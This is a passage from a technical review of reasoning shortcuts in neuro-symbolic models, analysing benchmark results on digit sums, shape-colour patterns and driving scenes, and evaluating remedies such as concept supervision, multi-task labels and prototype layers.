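A model trained without concept annotations has no reason to use its output "7" for the digit 7, so evaluators have to match the names before they can score anything. Bortolotti and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. On annotated test data, they compute the correlation between each true value and each predicted value, such as between "the image shows a 3" and "the model outputs 7".
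2. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. It does so without trying all 3.6 million ways to pair ten digits with ten outputs.
3. They rename the true values according to this pairing and compute the concept scores.
4. They feed the renamed true concepts into the learned rules and compare the resulting labels with the correct ones. The F1 score of these labels is the rule score.

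Matching works well if the model has only renamed the digits, but it cannot separate digits the model has merged. Suppose a model outputs "4" for every even digit and "7" for every odd one. The algorithm pairs "4" with one of the even digits and "7" with one of the odd ones, so the model gets 20% of the digits right. The model never outputs the other eight labels, so the algorithm pairs them arbitrarily.

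Merged concepts can also lower the rule score without any separate fault in the rules. Evaluators test all 100 combinations of digits, but only four lead to cells that the model uses. The other 96 cells can contain anything, so the score will be near chance even if the model has learned perfectly that its two symbols must differ for the sum to be odd.

### Experiments on addition and parity

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on 42,000 pairs of digits, with addition as a control and parity as the test. Every possible pair occurred in training, and every model read the digits one at a time. DeepProbLog received the true rules, and the others had to learn them. For example, Deep Symbolic Learning learns a truth table, and the concept bottleneck model learns a weight for each pair of predicted digits. The self-explaining network computes the weight of each concept from the image.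 The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs.

| Model | Addition: labels | Addition: concepts | Addition: rules | Parity: labels | Parity: concepts | Parity: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules given | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 | 0.43 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
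| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Same, with probabilistic logic | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Same, with BEARS | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The addition results agree well with the theory. The bottleneck model and Deep Symbolic Learning recovered both the digits and the addition table from the sums alone. The self-explaining network did worse, but the theorem does not cover it because its inference layer depends on the image as well as the concepts.

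On the parity task, every model that learned its rules had concept scores below 0.5 and rule scores near or below chance, although the predicted labels were mostly correct. Deep Symbolic Learning got 20% of the digits right, which again suggests that it reduced each digit to its parity. Supplying the true rules helped, but DeepProbLog still misread about half the digits.

In a third experiment, the models sorted rendered scenes of two to four objects into three classes, one of which required a large cube and a large cylinder. An object detector first cut out the objects. DeepProbLog, the bottleneck model and the probabilistic version of Deep Symbolic Learning all had a label F1 of 0.99, but their concept F1 was between 0.19 and 0.25.

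The two models with learned rules had a rule score of 0.01, which is hard to interpret because guessing among three equally common classes would give about 0.33. The scenes allow about 86 million combinations of concepts, so the researchers tested the rules on a random sample of 100. If they drew combinations of four objects uniformly, more than 60% would fit none of the three classes. The sample may therefore have been very unlike the training scenes.

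### Good concepts with poor rules

Accurate concepts do not guarantee correct rules. In one version of the addition experiment, Bortolotti and colleagues supplied the bottleneck model with annotations for two of the ten digits. Its label F1 was 0.98 and its concept F1 was 0.99, but its rule score was 0.67. When the researchers entered the true digits directly, the learned rules gave the right sum in 59% of cases.

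The difference must lie in the form of the input. During normal use, the inference layer receives the extractor's full set of probabilities, such as 0.6 for "3" and small probabilities for other digits. The rule test instead gives it a probability of 1 for "3". A layer that has adapted to spread-out probabilities can fail on this input, even though the most probable digit is the same. Without annotations, the same model had a rule score of 1.00, so annotating a few concepts can make the rules worse.

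Missing training data can also leave the rules wrong. Bortolotti and colleagues trained the bottleneck model on the parity task without any pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it on those pairs. They varied whether the model received annotations for all concepts and whether they trained it directly on the rules, with true concepts as inputs and correct labels as outputs.

| Concept annotations | Rule training | Labels, seen pairs | Rules, seen pairs | Labels, unseen pairs | Rules, unseen pairs |
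|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| No | Yes | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

All the unseen pairs have an odd sum, so a label F1 of 0.01 means the model almost always answered "even". Concept annotations raised this score only to 0.40. The annotations help the model recognize the digits, but 25 of the 100 cells in its rule table never come up in training, and recognizing the digits does not fill them in.

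Rule training alone did not help with the labels. This is surprising because the parity of a sum doesn't depend on the order of the digits. If the same network reads both digits and the layer has learned the true rule, a model that labels the pair (7, 4) correctly must also label (4, 7) correctly. The layer was therefore probably not applying the rule from its training on true digits to the extractor's soft probabilities.

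With both kinds of help, the model scored 0.97 on the labels of unseen pairs. Its rule score on those pairs was 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so the rules still varied a lot between runs.

### Reading concepts from an ordinary network

An ordinary network goes straight from image to label, so evaluators have to look for concepts in its internal numbers. The rsbench software uses TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues proposed in 2018. Bortolotti and colleagues describe the procedure in their 2024 paper:

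1. Run annotated images through the network and record the embedding h(x), usually the outputs of the second-to-last layer.
2. For each concept, train a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of images with the concept from those without it. The classifier's weights form a vector v, which points in the direction of "more of this concept".
3. For each test image, compute how the network's output f(x) would change if the embedding moved in that direction. If the result is positive, report the concept as present:

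∂f(x)/∂h(x) · v > 0.

The researchers warn that this can give wrong results for concepts that are not linearly separable in the embedding. Suppose a network places images at the four corners of a square, with the concept present at two opposite corners and absent at the other two. The position determines the concept exactly, but no straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four corners right. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, TCAV can fail even when the linear classifiers do well on held-out data, and can then underestimate the quality of the concepts that the network has learned.

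The last step has a further weakness, because the sign of the product measures whether a concept would raise the output, not whether the image contains it. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, r and p, where r is 1 if there is a red light, p is 1 if there is a pedestrian, and each is otherwise 0. The network's score for "stop" is r + p. The gradient is (1, 1) for every image, and the vector for "pedestrian" is (0, 1), so their product is always 1. TCAV would report both a pedestrian and a red light in every scene, including empty ones. Yet the network distinguishes the two perfectly, and the linear classifier from step 2 would have been right every time.

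The same thing happens whenever a linear output layer directly follows the embedding. The gradient of an output score is then constant, so two images evaluated for the same output would get identical concepts.

The errors behind an ordinary network's low concept score may therefore include errors made by the probe, and evaluators cannot separate these from the network's own without trying another method. A neuro-symbolic model passes its concept predictions to the rules, so an error in them is an error in what the model uses. Bortolotti and colleagues plan to replace TCAV with newer techniques for analysing networks' internal workings.

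### An uneven comparison with bottleneck models

Since a concept bottleneck model without concept annotations amounts to an ordinary network, Bortolotti and colleagues gave it some annotations in their main experiments:

- 100 examples of the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9 for MNAdd-EvenOdd;
- 20 examples of red figures, squares and circles for Kand-Logic;
- about 700 examples, covering nine of the 21 concepts, for SDD-OIA.

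Only the bottleneck model received concept annotations, so the comparison is uneven. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, it had a concept F1 of 0.44, while DeepProbLog had only 0.06. But a model that recognised the four annotated digits perfectly and got the other six wrong could score 0.40. The result is therefore not evidence that bottleneck models learn better concepts from labels. DeepProbLog might have gained even more from the same annotations, because when addition is a fixed rule, annotating 4 and 9 is enough to rule out every shortcut in this task.

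Evaluators could make the comparison fairer by giving all models the same annotations and scoring the annotated and unannotated values separately. The 2025 experiments avoided the problem by training the bottleneck model without annotations and matching its outputs afterwards. Concept scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same type of model.

The type of inference layer also affects the results. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the bottleneck model's poor label scores on Kand-Logic (0.36) and SDD-OIA (0.60) to its linear layer, which is too simple for the rules. Its concept errors on these two tasks therefore don't show that it learned a shortcut. For the digit tasks in 2025, the researchers replaced the linear layer with the one that has a weight for each pair of digits.

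### Pretrained vision models

Large vision models have learned to recognise many objects, so they might supply better concepts than a network trained only on task labels. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this in a limited form with CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with their captions. They saved CLIP's embeddings of the benchmark images, trained a predictor of the task labels on them, and read out the concepts with TCAV. They did not use CLIP directly to identify the concepts in an image. The table compares the F1 scores obtained with CLIP with those of an ordinary network.

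| Task | Ordinary network: labels | Ordinary network: concepts | CLIP: labels | CLIP: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-EvenOdd | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Kand-Logic | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| SDD-OIA | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

CLIP's features made Kand-Logic much easier to solve but did not improve the concept scores on any task. On Kand-Logic, a concept F1 of 0.32 is about what guessing among three colours or three shapes would give. But a network that predicts the labels almost perfectly must encode some information about colours or shapes. It may encode only patterns such as "all the same colour", or TCAV may have failed to detect the individual colours and shapes.

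CLIP also had the highest label F1 of the five models under SDD-OIA's emergency rule, at 0.81, compared with 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks and 0.62 for DeepProbLog. This is weak evidence that its concepts are better. Developers can replace the rules in a neuro-symbolic model, but they have to retrain a predictor without explicit rules before it can apply a new one. Until then, its score partly depends on how often the old answer is still right.

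Vision-language models, which can answer written questions about an image, could supply concepts more directly. Developers could ask one whether a scene contains a pedestrian and pass the answer to fixed rules. If they never train it on the task labels, the labels can't push it towards concepts that merely fit them. It will still make mistakes, but any that change the decision will lower label accuracy, so developers can detect them. Fine-tuning on the labels brings back the risk of reasoning shortcuts, because it corrects only the mistakes that change a label. Good initial concepts should still help, since training on labels tends to reinforce the concepts a model already has.

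Another option is to have such a model annotate the training images. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) describe these annotations as a cheaper but potentially unreliable substitute for human ones, but do not test them. Whether the annotations reduce shortcuts depends on which errors the annotating model makes.

Suppose it annotates 1,000 driving scenes and gets 100 wrong. In 60 of these, it marks a rider as a person, and in the other 40 it marks a red light as green where nothing else requires the car to stop. Checking the annotations against the correct actions exposes the 40 traffic light errors, because the rules would let the car go when it should stop. Removing those scenes raises the share of correct annotations from 90% to about 94%. The other 60 errors pass the check because the car must stop for both riders and people. A model trained on the remaining annotations would learn to confuse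 riders with people, and training on the action labels would not correct this.

In this case the error has moved from the training objective to the annotations. Similarly, models reproduced human annotators' omissions for left turns in BDD-OIA. Evaluators need a record of the concepts from another source to tell whether a vision-language model has removed shortcuts or only moved them. They should also count errors that change the label separately from those that don't.

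## The measured gap between task accuracy and concept correctness

An early warning about the gap between task accuracy and concept correctness came from SATNet, a 2019 neural-network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Its developers connected it to an image classifier and trained both together on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles in which every given number was an image of a handwritten digit. The model solved 63.2% of 1,000 test puzzles. The developers put the limit at 74.8%, the chance that a classifier with 99.2% accuracy reads every given digit in an average puzzle correctly. The model had apparently learned to read digits and play Sudoku without labels for the individual images.

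Chang, Flokas and colleagues found in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023, first released in 2020) that the training had included labels for individual digit images after all. The loss compared all 81 cells of each puzzle with the completed grid, including the given cells. If a given cell contained an image of a 5, the loss for that cell trained the classifier directly to output 5. With an average of 36.2 given digits per puzzle, the training set supplied about 326,000 labelled digits.

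When Chang and colleagues excluded the given cells from the loss, the model solved no puzzles, not even those it had trained on. A version that received the digits as symbols solved 97.6% of its test puzzles with or without this change. The original result also depended on the random starting point. With the leak in place, eight of ten runs failed completely, and the average test accuracy was 11.9%. In the successful runs, the model began to solve puzzles only after the classifier had learned to read digits from the leaked labels.

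In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues list this work among the early observations of reasoning shortcuts. But none of these runs fits the strict definition, because the successful runs had good concepts and the model never learned the task without the leak. The case shows that a model's task score can depend on concept labels that nobody meant to supply. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, later reached full accuracy without the leak by pre-training the model without digit labels.

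### Sums of even and odd digits

The 2024 rsbench paper contains the broadest comparison published up to then. Bortolotti and colleagues trained five models on three tasks, with ten runs per model, and reported averages and standard deviations. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks received the rules, and the concept bottleneck model received some concept annotations. The concept scores for the ordinary network and the CLIP predictor depend on TCAV.

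| MNAdd-EvenOdd | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 ± 0.04 | 0.06 ± 0.08 | 0.61 ± 0.08 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 ± 0.10 | 0.05 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.01 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.89 ± 0.13 | 0.44 ± 0.07 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| Ordinary network | 0.57 ± 0.38 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.34 |
| CLIP features | 0.62 ± 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.17 |

DeepProbLog is the clearest case of a shortcut in the comparison, because it got nearly all the sums right while misidentifying nearly all the digits.

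Only three sums occur in this task (6, 10 and 12), and half of the pairs add up to 10, so a model that ignores the images and always answers 10 has a label F1 of 0.22. This is the baseline for the other label scores. The ordinary network's average of 0.57, with its very large standard deviation, is consistent with about half the runs solving the task and the other half always answering 10. Its average concept score would then mix the two groups. Logic Tensor Networks and the CLIP predictor did better than the baseline but still got many sums wrong, so their concept errors may come partly from a shortcut and partly from incomplete training.

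The bottleneck model's concept score depends heavily on its annotations for four of the ten digits. Its low collapse shows that it used almost all ten outputs, so some of its errors on the other six digits could come from swapped labels.

The published setup also leaves some doubt about how DeepProbLog reached its result. The text describes a network that processes each digit separately, but the listed layers take both digits as a single image, which would allow many more shortcuts. Training also included a term meant to encourage varied concepts, but the formula as printed would penalise variety. If the code has the same sign, the term pushed the model towards using fewer digits.

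### Patterns of shapes and colours

| Kand-Logic | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.87 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |
| Ordinary network | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.33 ± 0.01 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| CLIP features | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.32 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.01 |

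The bottleneck model did not learn this task, with a label F1 of 0.36. If positive and negative examples are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33, and one that guesses at random scores 0.50.

Its linear layer explains the failure. The layer adds up one score for each figure's colour and compares the total with a threshold, so it cannot recognise whether two figures have the same colour. For example, the totals for red–red and blue–blue have the same sum as the totals for red–blue and blue–red, so no threshold can separate the same-colour pairs from the mixed pairs. The rule in Kand-Logic consists entirely of such comparisons, so this layer would fail even with perfect concepts. The model's concept F1 of 0.59, the best in the table, mainly reflects the 20 annotated examples it received.

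DeepProbLog's labels were mostly right, but its concept F1 of 0.25 is lower than the roughly 0.33 expected from guessing among three colours or three shapes. The standard deviation of 0.15 for the labels suggests that some runs solved the task almost completely while others fell well short. Only the runs that solved it can count as shortcuts, and the averages do not show how accurate their concepts were. The results for Logic Tensor Networks and the ordinary network are even less clear, since both had label scores of only about 0.75.

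The five models also did not all receive the same input. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the bottleneck model received the nine figures already cut out, one at a time, while the other two received the complete images.

### Driving scenes

The next table lists the models by concept F1, from highest to lowest. Its last column shows label F1 under the emergency rule, which lets the car pass a red light.

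| SDD-OIA | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Label F1, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.04 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.45 ± 0.05 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 0.86 ± 0.04 | 0.62 ± 0.09 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 ± 0.04 | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 ± 0.18 | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.28 | 0.47 ± 0.19 |
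| CLIP features | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.06 |

The baseline for concept F1 is much higher here than on the digit task, so the scores of 0.49 and 0.06 are not directly comparable. An appendix to the rsbench paper reports a variant of TCAV that used only about 1% of the concept combinations, so it gave nearly the same answer for every scene, yet it still had a concept F1 of 0.42. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, the ordinary network and the CLIP predictor all score within 0.07 of that.

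The same variant had a concept accuracy of 0.74, which helps explain the high baseline. A model that always gives the more common answer and is right 74% of the time has an F1 of 0.85 for that answer and 0 for the other, which averages to 0.43. The software therefore probably averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", although the paper describes an F1 score for "yes" alone.

The ordinary network's label scores are consistent with nine runs at 0.99 and one failed run at 0.39. The successful runs show that the images contain enough information to predict the actions. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks had the correct rules and started from a pretrained image network, but they reached only about 0.8. They could have fitted the task better, so some of their concept errors are ordinary mistakes. Their high collapse shows that they also merged concepts. Since they still predicted the labels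 this well, the merged concepts are probably ones that the rules treat alike.

Bortolotti and colleagues again blame the linear layer for the bottleneck model's poor labels, but this explanation is less convincing here than on Kand-Logic because a linear layer can represent these rules. For a left turn, it could add 1 for each favourable concept, subtract 4 for each obstacle or other concept that forbids the turn, and permit the turn if the total is above 0.5. With correct concepts, the layer could have learned to do this, so the poor labels were probably caused by concept errors, training difficulties, or both.

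The paper's conclusion that learning high-quality concepts is "a far-from-solved problem" is fair for the models it tested. But the gap between task accuracy and concept correctness varies greatly between tasks, and only DeepProbLog on the digit task has nearly perfect task accuracy and directly readable concepts that are almost all wrong.

### What later runs found

Later work supports the main DeepProbLog results. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, report a concept F1 for standard DeepProbLog of 4% on MNAdd-EvenOdd and 25% on Kand-Logic, compared with 6% and 25% in 2024. The difference on MNAdd-EvenOdd is well within the spread between runs.

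DeepProbLog also misread almost every digit when van Krieken and colleagues recomputed the scores for MNAdd-EvenOdd. The low concept scores are therefore not limited to the rsbench runs, regardless of the sign of the variety term in their code.

The driving results are less certain. Van Krieken and colleagues found bugs in the code for the BDD-OIA scores, and the rsbench code had the same bugs. SDD-OIA's concept scores may need recalculating because it has the same 21 concepts and uses the same type of average.

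Scores from different papers can also differ because researchers read out the concepts in different ways. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), which uses an audited version of BDD-OIA with six concepts, distinguishes between the extractor's own predictions and the most probable combination of concepts that agrees with the model's predicted label.

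Suppose an extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.4 and "pedestrian" 0.1, and the model predicts "stop". The extractor alone detects neither. But "neither" would mean "go", so the label-based method rules it out and selects the most probable remaining combination, a red light without a pedestrian. If there really is a red light, the concept score improves even though the extractor missed it. The 2026 paper bases its main results on the extractor's own predictions, which better measure what the network has learned to recognize.

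### The emergency test

Under the emergency rule, the CLIP predictor lost 9 points of label F1, Logic Tensor Networks 10, the bottleneck model 15, DeepProbLog 18 and the ordinary network 46.

Models with higher concept F1 tended to predict labels less well under the new rule, with a rank correlation of −0.7 between the two scores. The bottleneck model had the highest concept F1 (0.61) and the lowest label score (0.45), while the CLIP predictor had the lowest concept F1 (0.43) and the highest label score (0.81). Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the test does not support the idea that higher concept F1 predicts better transfer to a new rule.

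The main problem is that the test may have differed between models. Only DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks have explicit rules to replace, and Bortolotti and colleagues do not explain whether or how the other three models received the emergency rule.

The researchers may simply have compared the old predictions with the new labels. Suppose that in 30 of 100 emergency scenes only a red light stands in the car's way. The old rule labels these scenes "stop" and the new one labels them "go", while both give the same labels to the other 70. A network that applies the old rule perfectly would match 70% of the new labels, however well it distinguishes red lights from pedestrians.

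This explanation does not fully account for the results either. The ordinary network and the CLIP predictor were about equally good at the original task, so they should have had similar scores if both kept applying the old rule, but they scored 0.47 and 0.81. The researchers might have retrained the CLIP predictor, or the new images might differ from the training images in a way that affected only the network trained from scratch. Either way, the difference would not be evidence about the concepts TCAV extracted.

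Only DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks allow a reasonably fair comparison, and here too the model with the higher concept F1 did worse under the new rule. Logic Tensor Networks scored 10 points higher under that rule, a difference of about three standard errors. DeepProbLog's 3-point lead in concept F1 is less certain, at about two standard errors.

An average over 21 concepts is a poor guide to performance on this test. Under the new rule, red lights no longer block the road but obstacles still do, so a model has to tell them apart. A model can raise its average by recognising right-hand lanes better and still drive at pedestrians because it confuses them with red lights. A more informative score would measure only the confusions that change the answer under the new rule.

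For a model with fixed rules, perfect concepts must lead to perfect labels under any correct new rule. The emergency test is consistent with this but does not show how much a partial improvement in concepts helps. To find out, researchers could feed every model's predicted concepts into the same emergency rule. They could also check whether, among the ten runs of a single model, those with better concepts also have better labels.

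### Learning one task after another

Experiments on continual learning, in which a model must learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones, provide better evidence. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, 2023) trained DeepProbLog on task sequences with and without shortcuts.

In the sequence without shortcuts, the model learned digit addition in nine stages, starting with the sums 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. DeepProbLog received no concept annotations and used dark experience replay, which stores some old examples along with the model's earlier outputs and mixes them into later training. After the last stage, DeepProbLog got 68% of the labels and 81% of the concepts right. A concept bottleneck model with the same replay method reached only 19% and 53%, although it had annotations for 10% of the examples. The fixed rules helped because DeepProbLog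 could not forget them, whereas the bottleneck model also had to preserve its learned layer.

The results were very different when the tasks allowed shortcuts. One sequence began with the four even-digit sums from MNAdd-EvenOdd and continued with all sums of two odd digits. Without concept annotations, DeepProbLog got only about 10% of unseen combinations right. Learning to misread the even digits would explain this, because the model would then get every sum of one even and one odd digit wrong.

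The other sequence used a version of CLE4EVR in which the model had to decide whether two objects shared colour, shape, both or neither. Each of the five stages introduced two new colours and two new shapes. The shortcuts did not directly reduce label accuracy on the stages themselves, but accuracy on new combinations of the same objects was only about 25%, which is what guessing would achieve if the four answers were equally common.

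Such a shortcut can develop with colours. Suppose the first stage contains only grey and red objects, and the model learns both colours correctly. The second contains only green and blue objects. The model can now classify green as red and blue as grey and still compare objects correctly within each stage. Replaying old examples does not correct this, because none of them pairs a green object with a red one. When such a pair appears in the test, the model predicts that the colours match.

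Annotating some concepts did not solve the problem by itself. With annotations for up to 10% of the examples, the replay method improved label accuracy on the training stages, but the model learned good concepts in one stage and lost them in the next. At the end, only about 20% to 50% of the concepts were right, and accuracy on unseen combinations stayed between 10% and 30%.

Marconato and colleagues' method, COOL, stores the model's concept predictions for old examples and penalises later changes to them. Compared with ordinary replay, it raised concept accuracy by about 30 percentage points on the digit sequence and 60 on CLE4EVR. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose by about 40 and 60 points, respectively. Annotating 1% of the examples, about 30 per stage for the digits and 12 for CLE4EVR, was enough for most of the gain.

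These experiments are more informative about transfer than the emergency test is, because they compare versions of the same model with the same fixed rules. DeepProbLog's labels depend on the image only through its concepts, so COOL could improve the labels for unseen combinations only by improving the concept predictions.

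## What remedies achieve on the benchmarks

Each of the four causes of shortcuts suggests a remedy: stricter rules, more informative data, an extra term in the loss or a more restrictive architecture. Researchers usually test remedies on MNAdd-EvenOdd, the digit-sum task with eight training sums. A network that reads each digit separately has 36 solutions on this task, the intended one and 35 shortcuts. The table shows how many solutions each remedy leaves in theory.

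| Remedy | Acts on | Extra annotation | Solutions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading each digit separately | architecture | none | 36 |
| Reconstruction penalty | loss | none | 2 |
| Entropy penalty | loss | none | 36, but it favours some over others |
| Annotating every 4 and 9 | data | about 3,360 digits | 1 |
| Predicting products as well as sums | knowledge | a second label for each pair | 1 |
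| Prototypes | data and architecture | 10 digits | 1, if images of the same digit cluster together |

The last five rows assume that the network also reads each digit separately. The reconstruction penalty leaves two solutions, the intended one and one that shifts every digit by 5, because only these keep all ten digits distinct. Products leave one solution because 0 × 6 = 0 determines how the network reads the even digits and 1 × 9 = 9 determines how it reads the odd ones.

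### Single remedies and combinations

In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues tested three remedies on networks that already read each digit separately. The reconstruction penalty (R) trains a second network to redraw the image from the concepts and some additional style variables. Concept supervision (C) adds a loss on the annotated 4s and 9s. The entropy penalty (H) is

1 − (1/k) Σ H(p(Cᵢ)), summed over the k concepts,

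where p(Cᵢ) is how often the model predicts each value on average, and the entropy H is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero when the model uses all values equally often. The table gives label F1 and then concept F1, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| R | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
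| H | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| C | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| R + H | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| R + C | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| H + C | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| R + H + C | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

No single remedy worked well, not even concept supervision, which in theory leaves only one solution. Combining concept supervision with the entropy penalty fixed most concepts for DeepProbLog and nearly all for Logic Tensor Networks. The semantic loss never exceeded 62%. Marconato and colleagues suggest that its separate label layer makes it easier for the model to predict the right sum from the wrong digits.

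Andolfi and Giunchiglia reran these remedies in 2025 with the 2023 code and found the same pattern. They also measured concept collapse, which helps explain the failures. With the reconstruction penalty alone, all three methods had a collapse of 0.70, meaning they used only three of the ten digits. In theory, the penalty prevents this, but only if the style variables contain no information about which digit the image shows. Otherwise, the second network can redraw a 2 and a 5 correctly even when the model calls both of them "4".

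DeepProbLog also used only three digits when trained with the entropy penalty, which should discourage this. If all the training pairs are equally common, the penalty is 0.02 for the intended solution and 0.53 for the shortcut that uses only 3, 5 and 7. Training evidently got stuck, perhaps because moving between solutions means getting sums wrong along the way. Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview of the field that entropy penalties are not guaranteed to reduce the number of shortcuts.

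### Adding a second task

Multi-task learning needs no concept annotations. Marconato and colleagues tested it in 2023 with three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The model had to predict each pair's sum, product, or both.

| Labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Products | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
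| Both | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

This is the clearest success in the 2023 paper, because one change worked for all three methods without reducing label F1. It is also the easiest case, because it uses only four digits and the researchers knew that the second task would remove the last shortcut.

Finding such a task is harder in practice. A second driving label that treats riders differently from people would force a model to tell them apart, but somebody has to think of that label and collect the data for it. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues suggest automating part of this by generating candidate rules with a program and checking which ones help with a shortcut counter.

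### Abductive learning and smoothing

Abductive learning does not reduce the number of solutions, because its search does not change an extractor that has learned a shortcut. Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that its concept F1 on MNAdd-EvenOdd was 3%. When they added ten annotated digits, along with rotated, shifted and distorted copies of them, it rose to 93%.

They still consider the result a failure because label F1 fell from 31% to 17%, and conclude that the concepts were poorly aligned with the task. But label accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, as expected when adding two digits that are each read with 95% accuracy (0.95² = 0.90). The low F1 probably comes from how it is averaged. Only three sums occur in the data, but any other sum the model predicts, even once, counts as a class with a score of zero. Three scores of about 0.95 averaged over 17 sums give 0.17.

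Smoothing makes a model less confident, for example by training it towards a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Smoothing concept predictions could make the model less certain of a shortcut, but a model that classifies a 3 as a 5 with a probability of 0.9 still misclassifies it. Marconato and colleagues (2023) mention smoothing among several similar heuristics but test only the entropy penalty.

### Prototypes from one example per concept

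Andolfi and Giunchiglia replace the last layer of the concept extractor with prototypes. Their method works as follows:

1. A network turns each labelled example into a list of numbers, its embedding. The average embedding of the examples for a value, such as the digit 3, is the prototype μ for that value.
2. The network computes the embedding z of a new image. The probability of value c is exp(−‖z − μ_c‖²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all values.
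3. The rules turn these probabilities into a label, and training adjusts the network to make the correct label more likely. The prototypes move with the network because it recomputes them from the labelled examples.

For example, if an image can only be a "3" or a "5", and its squared distance is 1 from the "3" prototype and 3 from the "5" prototype, the probability that it is a "3" is 88%.

Expanding the squared distance shows that step 2 is equivalent to an ordinary output layer with weights 2μ_c and biases −‖μ_c‖². Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that each update depends on both the rules and the distances to the prototypes. They say that ordinary networks lack this property, but the updates of the equivalent ordinary layer have the same form. The difference is that labelled images determine the weights in step 2. To misread 3s as 5s, the network would therefore have to place unlabelled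 3s near the labelled 5 and away from the labelled 3, although they look more like the 3.

The theoretical count relies on the strong assumption that all images of a digit lie closest to the same prototype and that different digits have different prototypes. This assumption alone excludes every shortcut that merges digits. That leaves two solutions in MNAdd-EvenOdd, so one labelled digit would be enough to choose between them.

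Results on Kand-Logic, the task with shapes and colours, suggest that the assumption does not hold in practice. If a model has labels for two of the three colours and keeps all three distinct, it should be able to work out the third by elimination. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's tests, the concept F1 of DeepProbLog with prototypes fell from 94% to 65% when one value was unlabelled and to 42% when two were. They place the prototypes for unlabelled values at random near the average of the known ones.

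### Results with ten digits and nine figures

The researchers labelled one image of each digit for MNAdd-EvenOdd and one figure for each of the nine combinations of shape and colour in Kand-Logic. They compared the prototypes to ordinary models, with and without pretraining on altered copies of the same labelled images. The table gives label F1 followed by concept F1, in percent.

| Task and method | No concept labels | Pretrained | Prototypes |
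|---|---|---|---|
| **MNAdd-EvenOdd** | | | |
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 4 | 95 / 55 | 98 / 96 |
| Semantic loss | 99 / 4 | 98 / 42 | 74 / 98 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 70 / 39 | 71 / 95 |
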